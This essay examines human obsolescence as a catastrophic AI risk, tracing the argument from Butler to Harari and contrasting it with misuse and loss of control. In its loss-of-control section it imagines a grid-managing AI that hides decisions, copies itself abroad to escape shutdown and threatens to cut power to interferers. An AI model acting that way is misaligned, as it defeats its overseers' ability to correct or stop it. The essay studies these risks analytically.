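# Human obsolescence as a catastrophic risk: the argument that people lose their value once machines surpass them

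## What does the argument claim?

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), human obsolescence, or redundancy, is the condition in which machines can do everything people are needed for, at least as well and as cheaply. Some writers regard this condition as a possible catastrophe in its own right. They worry that the owners of AI systems, and eventually everyone else, would have little further use for human beings. This could happen even if the systems did what their owners asked and no dictator used them against his enemies. The historian Yuval Noah Harari called the people in that position a "useless class".

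A hospital translator puts discharge letters into Portuguese and sits beside patients while a doctor gives them bad news. What would she lose if a machine did both better, making fewer mistakes with drug names, working at any hour, seeming kinder to patients, and costing the hospital less?

When a machine surpasses someone who works for a hospital, she loses her fees and some bargaining power, since the hospital no longer minds if she leaves. She may also lose her standing as the person who does the job best, and some of her sense that her work matters. She keeps her vote and her right to emergency care, and she may recover much of what she lost if she finds another trade. A driver who knocked her down would wrong her just as much as he would have before the machine surpassed her.

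The catastrophic argument extends the translator's case to everyone at once. She can move to another trade only because other trades still need people, and the benefits that support her in the meantime come largely from taxes on people who still have work. If nobody's work is needed, those jobs and that tax revenue both disappear. Any replacement then depends on whether someone taxes the income from the machines and passes it on, and whether anyone has a reason to.

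### The steps

Written out, the argument has four steps.

1. Machines surpass people in cognitive and emotional work.
2. Nobody then needs people to produce goods, to defend a country or to care for others.
3. People had their pay, their protection, their worth or their sense of purpose because others needed them, or because they were the most capable beings around.
4. People therefore lose these things, everywhere and for good.

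Step 1 comes close to what AI companies call artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can do all the economically valuable work people do. But machines could surpass people without making them redundant. Nurses lift and wash patients as well as advising them, so step 2 also requires capable robots. The machines must be cheap enough too, because a hospital would keep its nurses if a machine did the job better but cost ten times as much. Some patients may also want the company of a human being, which a machine can't provide however good it gets at conversation. People might still be paid to work even in an economy that could grow without their labour, as they are in a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo.

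The definition of obsolescence depends on what machines can do, even if no one yet uses them for the work. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) argues that this capability is itself the problem. It gives the example of keeping two-legged robots out of human footraces, which only partly helps because a person who knows that a machine could replace her already has the problem. That seems right about her self-respect but only partly right about her income. A law that reserved hospital translation for humans would protect a translator's income. Without such a law, the hospital could lower her fees just by threatening to replace her with a machine.

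The argument depends mostly on step 3, which combines very different kinds of claims. Some concern instrumental value, the value something has because it is useful for something else. The translator's skill had instrumental value to the hospital, and the machine has reduced it. Others concern moral worth, the value a being has for its own sake, which gives others reason to protect it whether or not it is useful. Still others concern power. Firms and governments need people's work, taxes, votes and military service, which gives people leverage over them. Strikes, for example, work because employers need their workers. This leverage doesn't measure anyone's moral worth, but it may explain why the powerful have so often treated people as if they had moral worth.

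The step also contains an "or" that readers can easily miss, between being needed and being the best. These are different, since most people are needed during their lives without being the best at anything. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) reports a view, popular with some enthusiasts of the technology, that once AI supersedes every human cognitive ability, discussion of the value of human contributions to mathematics, science and the arts becomes largely moot. It then offers chess as a precedent. Engines play far better than any human, yet the game still thrives. Players train with engines, revisit old theory with them, and have invented new forms of competition that allow varying amounts of machine help. So people can lose first place in an activity without losing their interest in it or their audience. But the example shows only what can happen when people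 stop being the best, not when they stop being needed, because no army or treasury ever depended on chess players.

Step 4 turns a misfortune into an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could have achieved. A mining town that loses its mine suffers a disaster, but its people can leave and the rest of the country can send help. The argument's conclusion follows only if people have nowhere else to go and no way to win back what they lost.

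### Three versions

The claim that people would "lose their value" can mean three things, and an argument for one often doesn't support the others.

In the social version, people lose their value to others, so employers stop paying them and governments stop protecting, educating or listening to them. The moral version holds that people would in fact be worth less, so a person who mattered a great deal in 1990 would matter less in a world with better minds. In the psychological version, people stop finding their own lives worthwhile, even if others treat them well.

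Suppose a landlord evicts a bedridden tenant when her nephew stops paying the rent. The landlord no longer values her, if he ever did, but nobody would conclude that she is now worth less. The complaint against him depends on her worth being unchanged, since otherwise he would only be responding to new information. The same is true of a state that abandons citizens it no longer needs. The social version of the argument could therefore come true without supporting the moral version.

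The psychological version does not depend on the other two. A man can feel useless even though his family loves him and the state pays his pension, and many neglected people do not think their lives are pointless.

Each version depends on a different part of the argument. The social version requires step 2 to be completely true, because people who are still partly needed keep some leverage. It also requires the part of step 3 that ties pay and protection to leverage. That is a causal claim, and wages and the record of past governments are evidence about it. If it is true, step 4 follows fairly naturally, since people without leverage would struggle to regain it. Researchers who write about gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as machines replace people in them, have this version in mind.

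The moral version hardly uses step 2. It goes directly from step 1 to the claim that worth depends on ability, which no labour statistic could confirm or refute. *The human biological advantage over AI* (2025) describes this position under the heading "lure of surrender". If AI is better and smarter than humans in almost every respect, standing in its way can look like parochial selfishness, and some might even call it wrong to hold back what they see as natural evolution.

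The moral version works better as an excuse for replacing people than as a warning against it. If people really were worth less than their machines, replacing them would be a smaller loss, and on some views no loss. Its opponents can still reasonably fear that influential people will believe it. Someone who thinks humans have become second-rate may see little reason to spend money on them, so a false moral claim could help bring about the social version.

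The psychological version depends on the claim that people need to be needed, or need to be good at something by a standard that machines have not made ridiculous. It doesn't require anyone to lose money. The harm could also come early, since the translator may feel it as soon as she sees what the machine can do. This version has difficulty with step 4. Even if people who grew up expecting to work become unhappy, the loss would be permanent only if their grandchildren, who never had that expectation, also found life empty.

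### How people actually argue it

Few people who make the argument keep its versions separate. In *Can Transformative AI Shape a New Age for Our Civilization?*, a survey of AI that might change society as deeply as the steam engine did, López Lobo and Del Ser Lorente (2024) list "Human Obsolescence" as one of twelve human obstacles to that change. Today's systems learn from material that people write and label. As systems come to generate their own training data and improve themselves, they argue, the need for human input falls, and people turn from producers of knowledge into consumers of what machines produce. A feedback loop then keeps people in that role, because the machines go on refining their output to suit what people consume. In their view, widespread purposelessness could follow, since work and creation have long been central to identity and self-worth.

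The argument opens with the instrumental value of human input to AI developers and ends with the psychological version, and very little connects the two. Most people have never labelled an image for a technology company, and their sense of purpose did not rest on being useful to one. López Lobo and Del Ser Lorente also mention evidence of "autophagy" in generative AI, the tendency of models to deteriorate when they train on their own output. This complicates their own mechanism. Their remedy is to build AI that complements people, including systems that depend on human collaboration, so that human input stays valuable. This is meant to stop step 2 from coming true. It leaves step 3 unchallenged, and it protects people only as long as nobody builds a rival system that works without them.

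In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used a group of large language models to analyze what guests had said about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews. The models sorted each guest's reasoning into premises and conclusions, filled in unspoken premises, and merged similar chains of reasoning under a common label. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the chains and accepted 196 without reservation. The study describes the arguments but does not assess whether they are sound.

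One of its labels, "AI renders humans obsolete and becomes successor species", covers seven chains from six speakers, half as many as the more familiar fear that a superintelligence with the wrong goals will eliminate humanity. In the reconstruction, AI systems match or exceed human thinking across broad domains. Humans then no longer contribute anything unique or necessary and become "a biological bottleneck". The machines can copy themselves and operate independently, or they are simply the next stage of development. They take over the dominant role on Earth and leave humans marginalized or obsolete.

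The opening follows steps 1 and 2 closely. The speakers then move from "unnecessary" to "marginalized" by describing machines that reproduce and run themselves, but they skip step 3 and never explain what being necessary had secured for people. The word "bottleneck" fills some of the gap, but it implies a judgement, because a thing is a bottleneck only in relation to some output that somebody wants more of. Slow human readers may well be a bottleneck to producing more scientific papers per year, but it is hard to see how human beings could be a bottleneck to human lives going well.

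Koçak and colleagues list only the causal steps under each label, which by design leaves out some value judgements. But the speakers also often left such judgements unstated. Across all the interviews, 42.5 per cent of the premises about what is good or bad were implicit, compared with about 9 per cent of the premises about present or past facts. An earlier version of the study gives the example of Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who lists "ikigai risk" alongside extinction and extreme suffering. He explicitly defines it as people losing meaning and purpose once AI surpasses all their abilities, but the models had to supply the premise that such a loss would be bad.

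The other versions appear in the same interviews, mostly in arguments about jobs. Four speakers held that mass job loss would cause a crisis of identity that income, leisure or redistribution could not fully repair. One put the social version in economic terms, arguing that capitalism abandons the median individual once the marginal product of labour (what one more worker adds to output) falls too low, and that the abandoned then turn to revolution or come under authoritarian control. Another speaker came nearest to stating the hidden premise when talking about sexual devices and men. The premise is reconstructed as "A group whose primary functions are replicated becomes unnecessary." It sounds plausible only to someone who already accepts that men, or people in general, exist to perform a function.

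The effect of the unspoken judgement is clearest when two groups of speakers share a forecast. In two chains on the pessimistic side of the study, speakers argue that the long-term future belongs to machines because machines can hibernate and repair themselves, while human bodies are fragile. In four chains on the optimistic side, speakers start from nearly the same facts and conclude that machines will carry life and the human legacy beyond Earth even if biological humans die. Another speaker thought extinction by AI less bad than extinction by an engineered disease, because with machines something interesting would at least continue to happen in the universe.

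## Who has made the argument, and what did each version add?

The idea that machines will inherit the Earth is older than computers. In June 1863 the Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter headed *Darwin Among the Machines* by Samuel Butler, a young English sheep farmer who signed it "Cellarius" and later became a novelist. Butler applied Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, published less than four years earlier, to clocks and steam engines. He argued that people keep and improve the machines that serve them, so usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for animals. Machines also improve much faster than animals, he wrote, and engineers keep giving them more power to regulate themselves. He predicted that people would eventually become "the inferior race", with less power and self-control than machines, and would be to machines what horses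 and dogs are to people.

The people in Butler's letter are overworked, though, rather than obsolete. They stoke the machines, repair them and build new ones, and Butler expected the machines to treat them kindly for that reason, as a farmer looks after his sheep. So he had already linked being needed to being protected in 1863, but he used the link to reassure his readers. He also saw that machines would depend on people for their survival as a kind only until they could reproduce by themselves, and he thought people would help them learn to do so because it would be profitable.

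He ended by demanding that every machine be destroyed, and said that anyone who thought this impossible was proving that human servitude had already begun. It is hard to tell how much of this he meant. Two years later he wrote to the same newspaper with nearly the opposite view, that machines are extra limbs people have grown outside their bodies.

### Labour that nobody would buy

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener had worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns automatically during the Second World War. Wiener (1948) mentioned Butler in *Cybernetics* and thought that automatic factories had made Butler's metaphor an immediate problem. Wiener's machines are obedient "mechanical slaves" rather than rivals for supremacy, and they harm the people who have to compete with them for work.

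Norbert Wiener argued that no wage a pick-and-shovel labourer could live on is low enough to compete with a steam shovel. He called this the devaluation of the human arm, and he expected computing machines to devalue the brain in the same way, "at least in its simpler and more routine decisions". People of average ability or below would then have "nothing to sell that it is worth anyone's money to buy". The economist Wassily Leontief later made a similar point by comparing workers with horses.

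Wiener did not think this would happen to everyone. Skilled carpenters and dressmakers had to some degree survived the first industrial revolution, and he thought skilled scientists and administrators might survive the second.

His answer was "a society based on human values other than buying or selling". He accepted that most people's labour might become worthless but denied that the change should be judged in market terms. He thought reaching such a society would take planning and struggle, so he took his warning to the Congress of Industrial Organizations, then one of the two big American union federations. One or two senior people there were sympathetic, but the warning went no further. He wrote that union officials understood disputes over pay and conditions well but were unprepared for questions about whether labour would exist at all. He also thought suppressing the research would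 not help, because it would pass to the most irresponsible engineers.

On Wiener's own account, the threat of a strike would soon be worth very little, so if workers have to struggle for a different kind of society, they would need to win before the machines arrive. Wiener did not discuss this difficulty.

The machines took much longer than Wiener expected. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), he predicted unemployment that would make the depression of the 1930s look like a "pleasant joke", but the number of Americans in work nearly tripled between 1948 and 2024. Other people made the same mistake. In *Death Is Optional*, a published conversation (Harari and Kahneman 2015), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman recalled that as a graduate student, more than fifty years earlier, he had thought computers displacing people was a serious and immediate problem. He said it was not one then, though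 it might be now. Harari replied with the story of the boy who cried wolf, saying that the wolf comes closer with every generation and one day arrives. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks past false alarms settle the matter, but it could be made after any number of failed predictions, so it isn't a reason to believe the next one.

### Shame before machines

Günther Anders, a German philosopher who had fled the Nazis and spent years in the United States, described a loss that people could suffer while still in work, unlike the lost wages of Wiener's labourer. In *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (1956; roughly, "the obsolescence of the human"), he describes visiting an exhibition of machines in California with a friend he calls T., who lowered his eyes, fell silent and hid his hands behind his back. Anders concluded that T. was ashamed to bring instruments as clumsy as his hands among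 such perfect machines. He called this feeling "Promethean shame", the shame people feel at the humiliatingly high quality of things they have made themselves. At bottom, he thought, they are ashamed that they were born rather than manufactured.

The hospital translator fears that her employer can replace her, but Anders thought modern people also suffered because nothing could replace them. A broken light bulb can be swapped for an identical one, which is not true of a dying man. In his view, people who felt this had come to judge themselves by a standard that suits products. He thought they were mistaken to do so, and did not believe that people were in fact worth less than their machines.

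This is the psychological version of the argument. Anders's evidence for it is weak, since one man's posture at an exhibition could have many other explanations.

### Heirs

I. J. Good removed Wiener's exemption for skilled scientists. Good, a British mathematician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the war, published an essay in 1965 about an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

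Good opened his 1965 essay by claiming that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In autobiographical notes from 1998, which the writer James Barrat later published, he suspected that "survival" should read "extinction". He now thought international competition would keep people from preventing a takeover by the machines. He had lost confidence that people could stay in control. This change is sometimes described as a new fear of obsolescence, but he had believed since 1965 that inventors would become unnecessary, and at the time it had not alarmed him.

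Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, was more cheerful about humans being replaced. In *Mind Children* (1988), he added the condition that Butler had thought remote, machines that can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves. In passages collected on organism.earth, he argues that people already keep much of their inheritance outside their genes, in libraries and computers. Once such machines exist, human culture will be able to pass from one generation of them to the next without biology, and human DNA will be "out of a job". Moravec wrote that the human race would be swept away, but that this would not be oblivion, because the machines are its "artificial progeny". Later writers built a moral case for successors on his idea that the machines are humanity's children and heirs.

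In a later book, *Robot*, Moravec thought that robots could price people out of food. Joy (2000) quotes the passage in *Why the future doesn't need us*. In a completely free market, robot industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, and drive the prices of all three beyond human reach. Moravec compared people with the marsupials of South America, most of which died out within a few thousand years after a land bridge let in northern mammals with slightly better metabolisms. Wiener's labourer could not sell his work, and Moravec added that the price of everything people need to buy would rise, so even those living on savings would eventually run out of money.

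Moravec then softened this. He argued that no market is completely free, and that governments could tax the robot industries to keep people "in high style", perhaps for a long while. That makes human survival depend on governments continuing to want to do so. As Joy tells it, Moravec's remedy was to pass laws requiring the robot industries to be "nice". Such laws may bind the robots, but they don't give anyone a reason to keep them in force.

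Moravec's forecasts about hardware have held up better than most. In 1988 he estimated that a humanlike computer would need ten trillion operations a second, which he expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he later raised the requirement to 100 trillion, because he now scaled up from the retina to the brain by volume instead of by number of neurons. He kept the date for the cheap machine at about 2030, since computing costs were falling faster than he had assumed. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) also expected cheap machines to have the hardware in the 2020s. In 2017, a graphics card costing less than $1,000 passed his original figure of ten trillion.

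In 1999 Moravec expected that by 2010 there would be mobile robots as big as people, with minds something like a lizard's, that could dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. In 2010 shops were selling robot vacuum cleaners instead. Capable robots have taken longer than he expected, which delays step 2 of the argument because it depends on them.

### People without leverage

Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, gave the fear its best-known title, but his article is mostly about his worry that robots, engineered organisms and tiny machines could copy themselves, and so let a few people, or one laboratory accident, do damage that once took a state. The passage about people nobody needs is a quotation from Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician whose bombs killed three people in the United States. Joy found it in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, where Kaczynski's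 name appears only on the next page. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but admitted that he "saw some merit in the reasoning".

Kaczynski supposes that machines can do everything better than people, and considers two cases. In the first, people hand over decisions little by little, because the machines decide better, until switching them off would amount to suicide. In the second, people keep control, but only a tiny elite holds it, and the masses are "superfluous, a useless burden on the system". A ruthless elite might kill them, and a humane one might lower the birth rate until they died out. An elite of "soft-hearted liberals" would feed everyone, find them wholesome hobbies and treat the discontented as patients. People would then live like domestic animals, as in Butler's version, but kept by other humans instead of machines.

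In this second case, the machines obey people, and the outcome depends entirely on the disposition of the elite because the masses cannot influence it. Kaczynski barely explains why the masses would be powerless. He says only that "improved techniques" will give the elite more control, although unemployed people have often voted, rioted and brought down governments.

Joy proposed "relinquishment", by which he meant that people should stop developing the most dangerous technologies and stop pursuing some kinds of knowledge. He cited as a precedent the American decision to abandon biological weapons, which came before the 1972 treaty. He admitted that robotics would be harder to give up, since companies were developing it for profit. His friend Danny Hillis, a computer designer, thought that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them, which may well be true but doesn't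 show that the changes would be good.

John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid answered Joy by recalling the 1950s, when futurists promised a nuclear power plant in every home and pessimists foresaw nuclear apocalypse. The comparison fits part of Joy's forecast. He thought molecular "assemblers", machines able to build almost anything atom by atom, were quite likely within twenty years, but none existed by 2020. He also thought an intelligent robot was possible by 2030, and that forecast is still open.

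Yuval Noah Harari drew on history to explain why unneeded people would also be powerless, which Kaczynski had not done. In *Homo Deus*, a talk with the same title as his book, Harari (2017) argued that even Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union built schools, hospitals and sewers for ordinary people because Hitler and Stalin needed healthy soldiers and workers who could read. If armies and factories stop needing the masses, elites and states lose that incentive. The result would be a class with "no military or economic usefulness and, therefore, also no political power". The book makes the broader claim, as summarized in Philstar's *A frightening world of tomorrow* (2019), that people will lose their economic and military usefulness, so economic and political systems will stop attaching much value to them. In a conversation with Kahneman, Harari applied the argument to medicine. He said new treatments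 reached everyone in the twentieth century partly because everyone was useful, so they might not reach everyone in the twenty-first.

Harari contributed the "therefore," and the 2025 essays on gradual disempowerment develop it further. The dictators' hospitals show that a ruler with no kindness may look after people he needs, but not that need is the only reason anyone looks after people. Harari did not really believe that it was. In the same talk he said that the Swedes would probably be all right, because their government has a tradition of welfare and would tax the big companies. He worried about textile workers in Bangladesh, since he could not imagine the American government taxing Google and Amazon to support them. If he is right about Sweden, usefulness is not the only source of political power, and institutions that people built while they were useful can keep protecting them afterwards,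 at least for a time.

Harari's military premise has held up badly. In 2015 he told Daniel Kahneman of the age of mass armies that "it's done, it's over." Since 2022 Russia and Ukraine have each sent hundreds of thousands of soldiers to the front, many of them into trenches, and have used drones alongside them.

Harari's phrase "useless class" also caused some confusion, which was partly his own fault. *The rise of the useless class* (Harari, 2017), an extract from the book, describes people "devoid of any economic, political or even artistic value". Harari imagines them passing their days with drugs and computer games, and asks what is so sacred about "useless bums" who live like that. His question suggests that they would matter less, which no fact about armies or factories could establish. He was more careful at Davos, where he limited the claim to the social version by saying that such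 people would be useless "from the viewpoint of the economic and political system", but not from that of their friends and family (Harari, 2020, *Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full*).

Harari based his account of the scale of the problem on a 2013 study by the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, which put 47 per cent of American jobs at high risk of automation. He reported it as a set of dated predictions, including a 99 per cent probability that telemarketers and insurance underwriters would lose their jobs to algorithms by 2033. Frey and Osborne had estimated only what would be technically possible, perhaps within a decade or two, and said they had not tried to estimate how many jobs would actually be lost. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they judged by hand whether computers could take over each of 70 occupations, then used a statistical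 model to extend those judgements to 702.

In a 2016 paper for the OECD, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn looked at the tasks that individual workers do and estimated that 9 per cent of jobs could be automated. Their figure was lower than the 2013 estimate of 47 per cent because people with the same job title often do different things, and many jobs that look routine include some work that is hard to automate. In the United States, a larger share of people aged 25 to 54 had jobs in 2024 than in 2013, but the deadline of 2033 has not passed, and machines can now do things that few researchers expected in 2013. The 47 per cent estimate was based on what a few experts then thought computers could soon do, so it is poor evidence about today's machines.

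## How does this risk differ from loss of control and from misuse?

Writers on catastrophic risk from AI have mostly worried about two other dangers. In loss of control, AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop them. In misuse, people deliberately use AI to cause harm.

Human obsolescence, loss of control, and misuse could each ruin a country with ten million people, an elected parliament, a conscript army, and a treasury funded mostly by taxes on wages.

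Misuse might take only one night. A defence minister could have an AI system read the opposition's messages, forge evidence of treason against its leaders and fly armed drones over parliament, and by morning he would govern alone. The system would have done what he asked, and the people who might have stopped him (other ministers, his officers and the company that supplied the software) would have found out too late.

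In the loss-of-control case, the government puts an AI system in charge of the ports and the electricity grid and tells it to keep goods moving. Engineers discover that it has been hiding some of its decisions. When they try to shut it down, they find that it has copied itself to computers abroad and can cut the power to anyone who interferes. The minister, the engineers and the company that built the system all want it switched off.

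Obsolescence could happen over twenty years without anyone planning it. Banks stop hiring clerks and ports stop hiring crane drivers because machines cost less. The army replaces its conscripts with drones, and the conscripts' parents are relieved. Revenue from wage taxes shrinks, and the government comes to depend on taxes from the four companies that own most of the machines. The companies ask for lower taxes. Parliament closes a university, then two hospitals, then cuts the benefit it had introduced for out-of-work clerks. Angry voters change governments, but strikes no longer do much damage, and each new government depends on the same four companies.

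| | Misuse | Loss of control | Obsolescence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose intention causes the harm? | The minister's | No person's; the system pursues something nobody wanted | Nobody's; many people make ordinary decisions to save money |
| Does any system disobey? | No | Yes | No |
| How fast does it happen? | Often hours or months | Anything from days to decades | Probably years or decades |
| Who could stop it? | Officials, soldiers, the software's supplier | Its developers before release; afterwards perhaps nobody | Parliament, while voters still have leverage |
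| Would obedient AI remove it? | No, and it might help the culprit | Yes | No |

Much technical safety research tries to make AI systems do what their operators want. Even if it fully succeeded, it would protect the country from the runaway grid but wouldn't help the clerks. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who once led a team at the AI company Anthropic, told Robert Wiblin in an August 2025 interview that people could lose control of the future even if every AI faithfully followed its operator's goals. Obedient machines might even replace people faster, since a port has a reason to keep its crane drivers if its machines sometimes ignore instructions.

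A company could instead build machines that look after everyone's interests, even against their owners' wishes. Such machines might refuse to help close the hospitals. But the four companies would have to choose to build machines designed to disobey their owners.

Obedience distinguishes these risks better than speed does. An AI system might take years to slip out of control, and obsolescence could arrive quickly if capable robots became cheap. The more important difference in timing is that the coup and the runaway grid each have a moment when someone can see what is happening and refuse to go along, while the clerks' country goes through hundreds of small decisions, most of them defensible and, for a long time, reversible.

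That reversibility also limits what the story proves. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes extinction and irreversible collapse from permanent disempowerment, which could happen while people survive and even prosper. It notes that handing decisions to machines does not amount to permanent disempowerment, because people may still be able to take the decisions back. Voters in the imagined country might still be able to take back the decisions they handed over.

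### How researchers have classified it

Early classifications treated human redundancy as a step towards some other disaster. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, listed "economic displacement of humans" among the social conditions that make an AI catastrophe more likely. They thought an economy in which machines do most of the trading and consuming would seem bleak to many people but would not by itself threaten human survival.

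In Critch and Krueger's account, the threat arises if people set up companies that run without human staff, perhaps in finance or manufacturing first and later in mining, oil and forestry. Once those companies can supply one another with everything they need, people lose their "trade leverage" over them. Critch and Krueger trace this idea to a 1951 lecture by Alan Turing. The machine economy's waste or use of resources could then make the Earth dangerous for people, unless the companies provided for them for some reason other than what people produce. Nobody would have been in charge of creating the machine economy as a whole, so perhaps nobody would have taken responsibility for making it safe.

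Critch and Krueger studied extinction and deliberately left out futures in which people survive without flourishing, partly to avoid arguing over what counts as a bad future. The clerks' country would therefore fall outside their study unless its people began to die out.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, sorted the dangers into malicious use, AI races, accidents within organizations, and rogue AIs. They put mass unemployment under AI races, because a company that keeps its human staff may lose to a rival that automates. They also put "enfeeblement" there. Even if someone provides for the unemployed, they argued, people may keep handing tasks to machines out of convenience, lose their reasons to learn, and end up not knowing how their civilization works. They compared the result to the film *WALL-E*.

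Enfeeblement can happen without obsolescence, and vice versa. A hospital translator may speak Portuguese as well as ever when the hospital stops calling her. A taxi driver who can't find his way without a satellite navigator has lost a skill, but passengers still pay him. A programme to keep people literate and fit would help with enfeeblement, but it wouldn't get the translator her work back.

The same overview blurs the line between obsolescence and rogue AI. It calls an AI "selfish" if the AI expands the influence of AI at people's expense, and it includes systems that automate a task and leave many people jobless, even if those systems have no concept of a human being. By that definition, a machine that obediently does the job its owner bought it for can count as selfish. The word may describe the effect on workers, but it attributes the employer's decision to a fault in the machine.

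*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, contrasts "decisive" risk, in which a superintelligent system causes an abrupt catastrophe, with "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller harms weaken society until some event causes an irreversible collapse. In her example, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and corporate resistance to taxes has helped to defeat plans for an adequate basic income. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments that no longer trust one another go to war.

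Obsolescence looks accumulative because it is slow and has many causes. But Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in collapse, while the clerks' country may never collapse, since its lights stay on and its ports run better than ever. The jobless citizens in her scenario can also still disrupt the system, and their unrest helps bring it down.

The difference affects whether monitors would notice the harm. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that watch for disruptions building towards a critical threshold, much as financial regulators watch for a banking crisis. Bodies looking for instability might miss a country that was stable but neglected most of its people. To the objection that past societies collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, she replies that today's world is far more interconnected. A stable order raises a different problem, because there would be no collapse to recover from.

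*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) comes closer to the argument about obsolescence. It compares six risks along seven dimensions, including intent, the number of agents involved, and whether causes lead to effects directly or through feedback. It classes AI-assisted biological attacks as intentional human acts with a direct path to harm. In sudden loss of control, one AI system does the damage, intentionally or not. Gradual loss of control is unintentional, involves many agents, and runs through feedback loops. In the paper's example, capable AI displaces workers, who can no longer afford what they need to survive and lose their autonomy.

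Chin observes that this risk is hard to prevent at the source because people want the capability that causes it. That seems right, and it differs from bioweapons, where a developer can try to remove the dangerous knowledge. Chin also calls the harm "internalized", meaning that it falls mainly on those involved in the activity, but a garment worker may lose her livelihood to machines in a country she has never visited. Chin's historical precedent is the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading helped to wipe almost $1 trillion off American share prices. Prices fell and rebounded in under half an hour, which makes the crash a poor model for a loss that is supposed to be permanent.

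The largest catalogue of AI risks splits obsolescence across several categories. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* lists more than 1,700 risks, collected from 74 earlier frameworks and sorted into 24 categories. One category, "economic and cultural devaluation of human effort", covers AI that can create economic or cultural value and so disrupt systems that rely on human effort. It includes a decline in people's appreciation of human skill. Another is "loss of human agency and autonomy", in which people hand over key decisions and may lose "the ability to shape a fulfilling life trajectory". Concentrated power and worsening inequality have separate entries. The wording has hardly changed since *The AI risk repository* (Slattery and colleagues, 2024) introduced the scheme.

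The first of these entries covers part of the social version of the argument, and the second covers part of the psychological version. Neither covers the possibility that institutions might stop protecting people they do not need, which is the step that would turn a bad labour market into a catastrophe. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also codes risks by whether a human or an AI caused them and whether the outcome was intended. The clerks' story would be coded as human and unintentional, as would a careless engineer's mistake, even though the clerks' story does not require anyone to be careless.

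### Is it only slow loss of control?

One objection to Chin's label is that obsolescence is a slower loss of control, and in some cases it is. If companies without staff own the mines and trade only with one another, no human controls the economy. People have also lost control in a country where everyone, including the owners of the four companies, wants the old arrangements back but nobody can run the ports without the machines.

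The term "loss of control" doesn't fit this risk when some people keep control. The owners of the four companies may get exactly what they want from their machines for the rest of their lives, and the machines would have no faults to repair.

Describing this risk as loss of control also leaves out people who never had any control. A garment worker under a dictatorship has no say in how the country is run, but she has some leverage as long as the dictator wants money from exporting shirts and needs workers to sew them. She loses that leverage once machines sew the shirts instead.

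The objection also can't account for the psychological version. A former crane driver on a generous state income could feel that his life has no point even if neither he nor his government had lost control of anything.

### Is it only concentration of power?

This new description fits the imagined country better, because four companies hold most of the wealth there and parliament does much of what they ask. It also fits Kaczynski's case of a tiny elite with obedient machines.

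Its supporters are right that obsolescence threatens people's income and protection chiefly when they depend on being useful and own very little. A landlord who has never worked is in no danger merely because nobody needs his labour. If every citizen held an equal share in the machines, and nobody could take it away, losing work would harm them far less, and most of the social version of the argument would fail.

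If parliament broke the four companies into four hundred, power would be less concentrated, but the new companies still wouldn't need clerks. Hendrycks and colleagues expect competition to drive automation, so the companies might replace their remaining staff faster. The usual remedy for concentrated power would therefore not help the clerks unless it also gave them shares or a secure claim on the taxes the companies pay.

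Concentration may also be partly a result of obsolescence. Citizens whose work a government needs can resist a few people who try to take everything, and they lose some of that ability when the government stops needing them. The coup may be partly a result of obsolescence too, because a defence minister with obedient drones doesn't have to worry, as one with a conscript army does, that the troops will refuse to fire. But in Critch and Krueger's scenario no human beings end up with power, so it isn't a case of concentration among a few people.

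### How gravely people rate it

In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers drawn from a list of 1,634 who had published at leading conferences the year before. They asked about high-level machine intelligence, which they defined as the point at which unaided machines can do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". This is very close to obsolescence, yet the answers were fairly optimistic. Critch and Krueger report median probabilities of 25 per cent for a good long-run outcome and 20 per cent for an extremely good one, against 10 per cent for a bad outcome and 5 per cent for an extremely bad one, such as extinction. Still, 48 per cent wanted society to give more priority to reducing the risks of AI, and only 12 per cent wanted less.

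Those answers are a decade old, and they don't show what kind of disaster the people who gave it a high chance had in mind. They may have been thinking of rogue machines, or of machines that worked perfectly for somebody else.

Specialists in AI risk gave much gloomier answers in late 2025, though to a different question. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds. The experts answered anonymously and could revise their ratings after reading one another's reasons. They used the 24 kinds of risk in the MIT scheme, and each estimated probabilities only for risks in areas they knew. On average, they gave AI-driven concentration of power an 18 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as they were. When asked to name their three greatest concerns,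 23.5 per cent included it, and only weapons and cyberattacks ranked higher, at 26.8 per cent.

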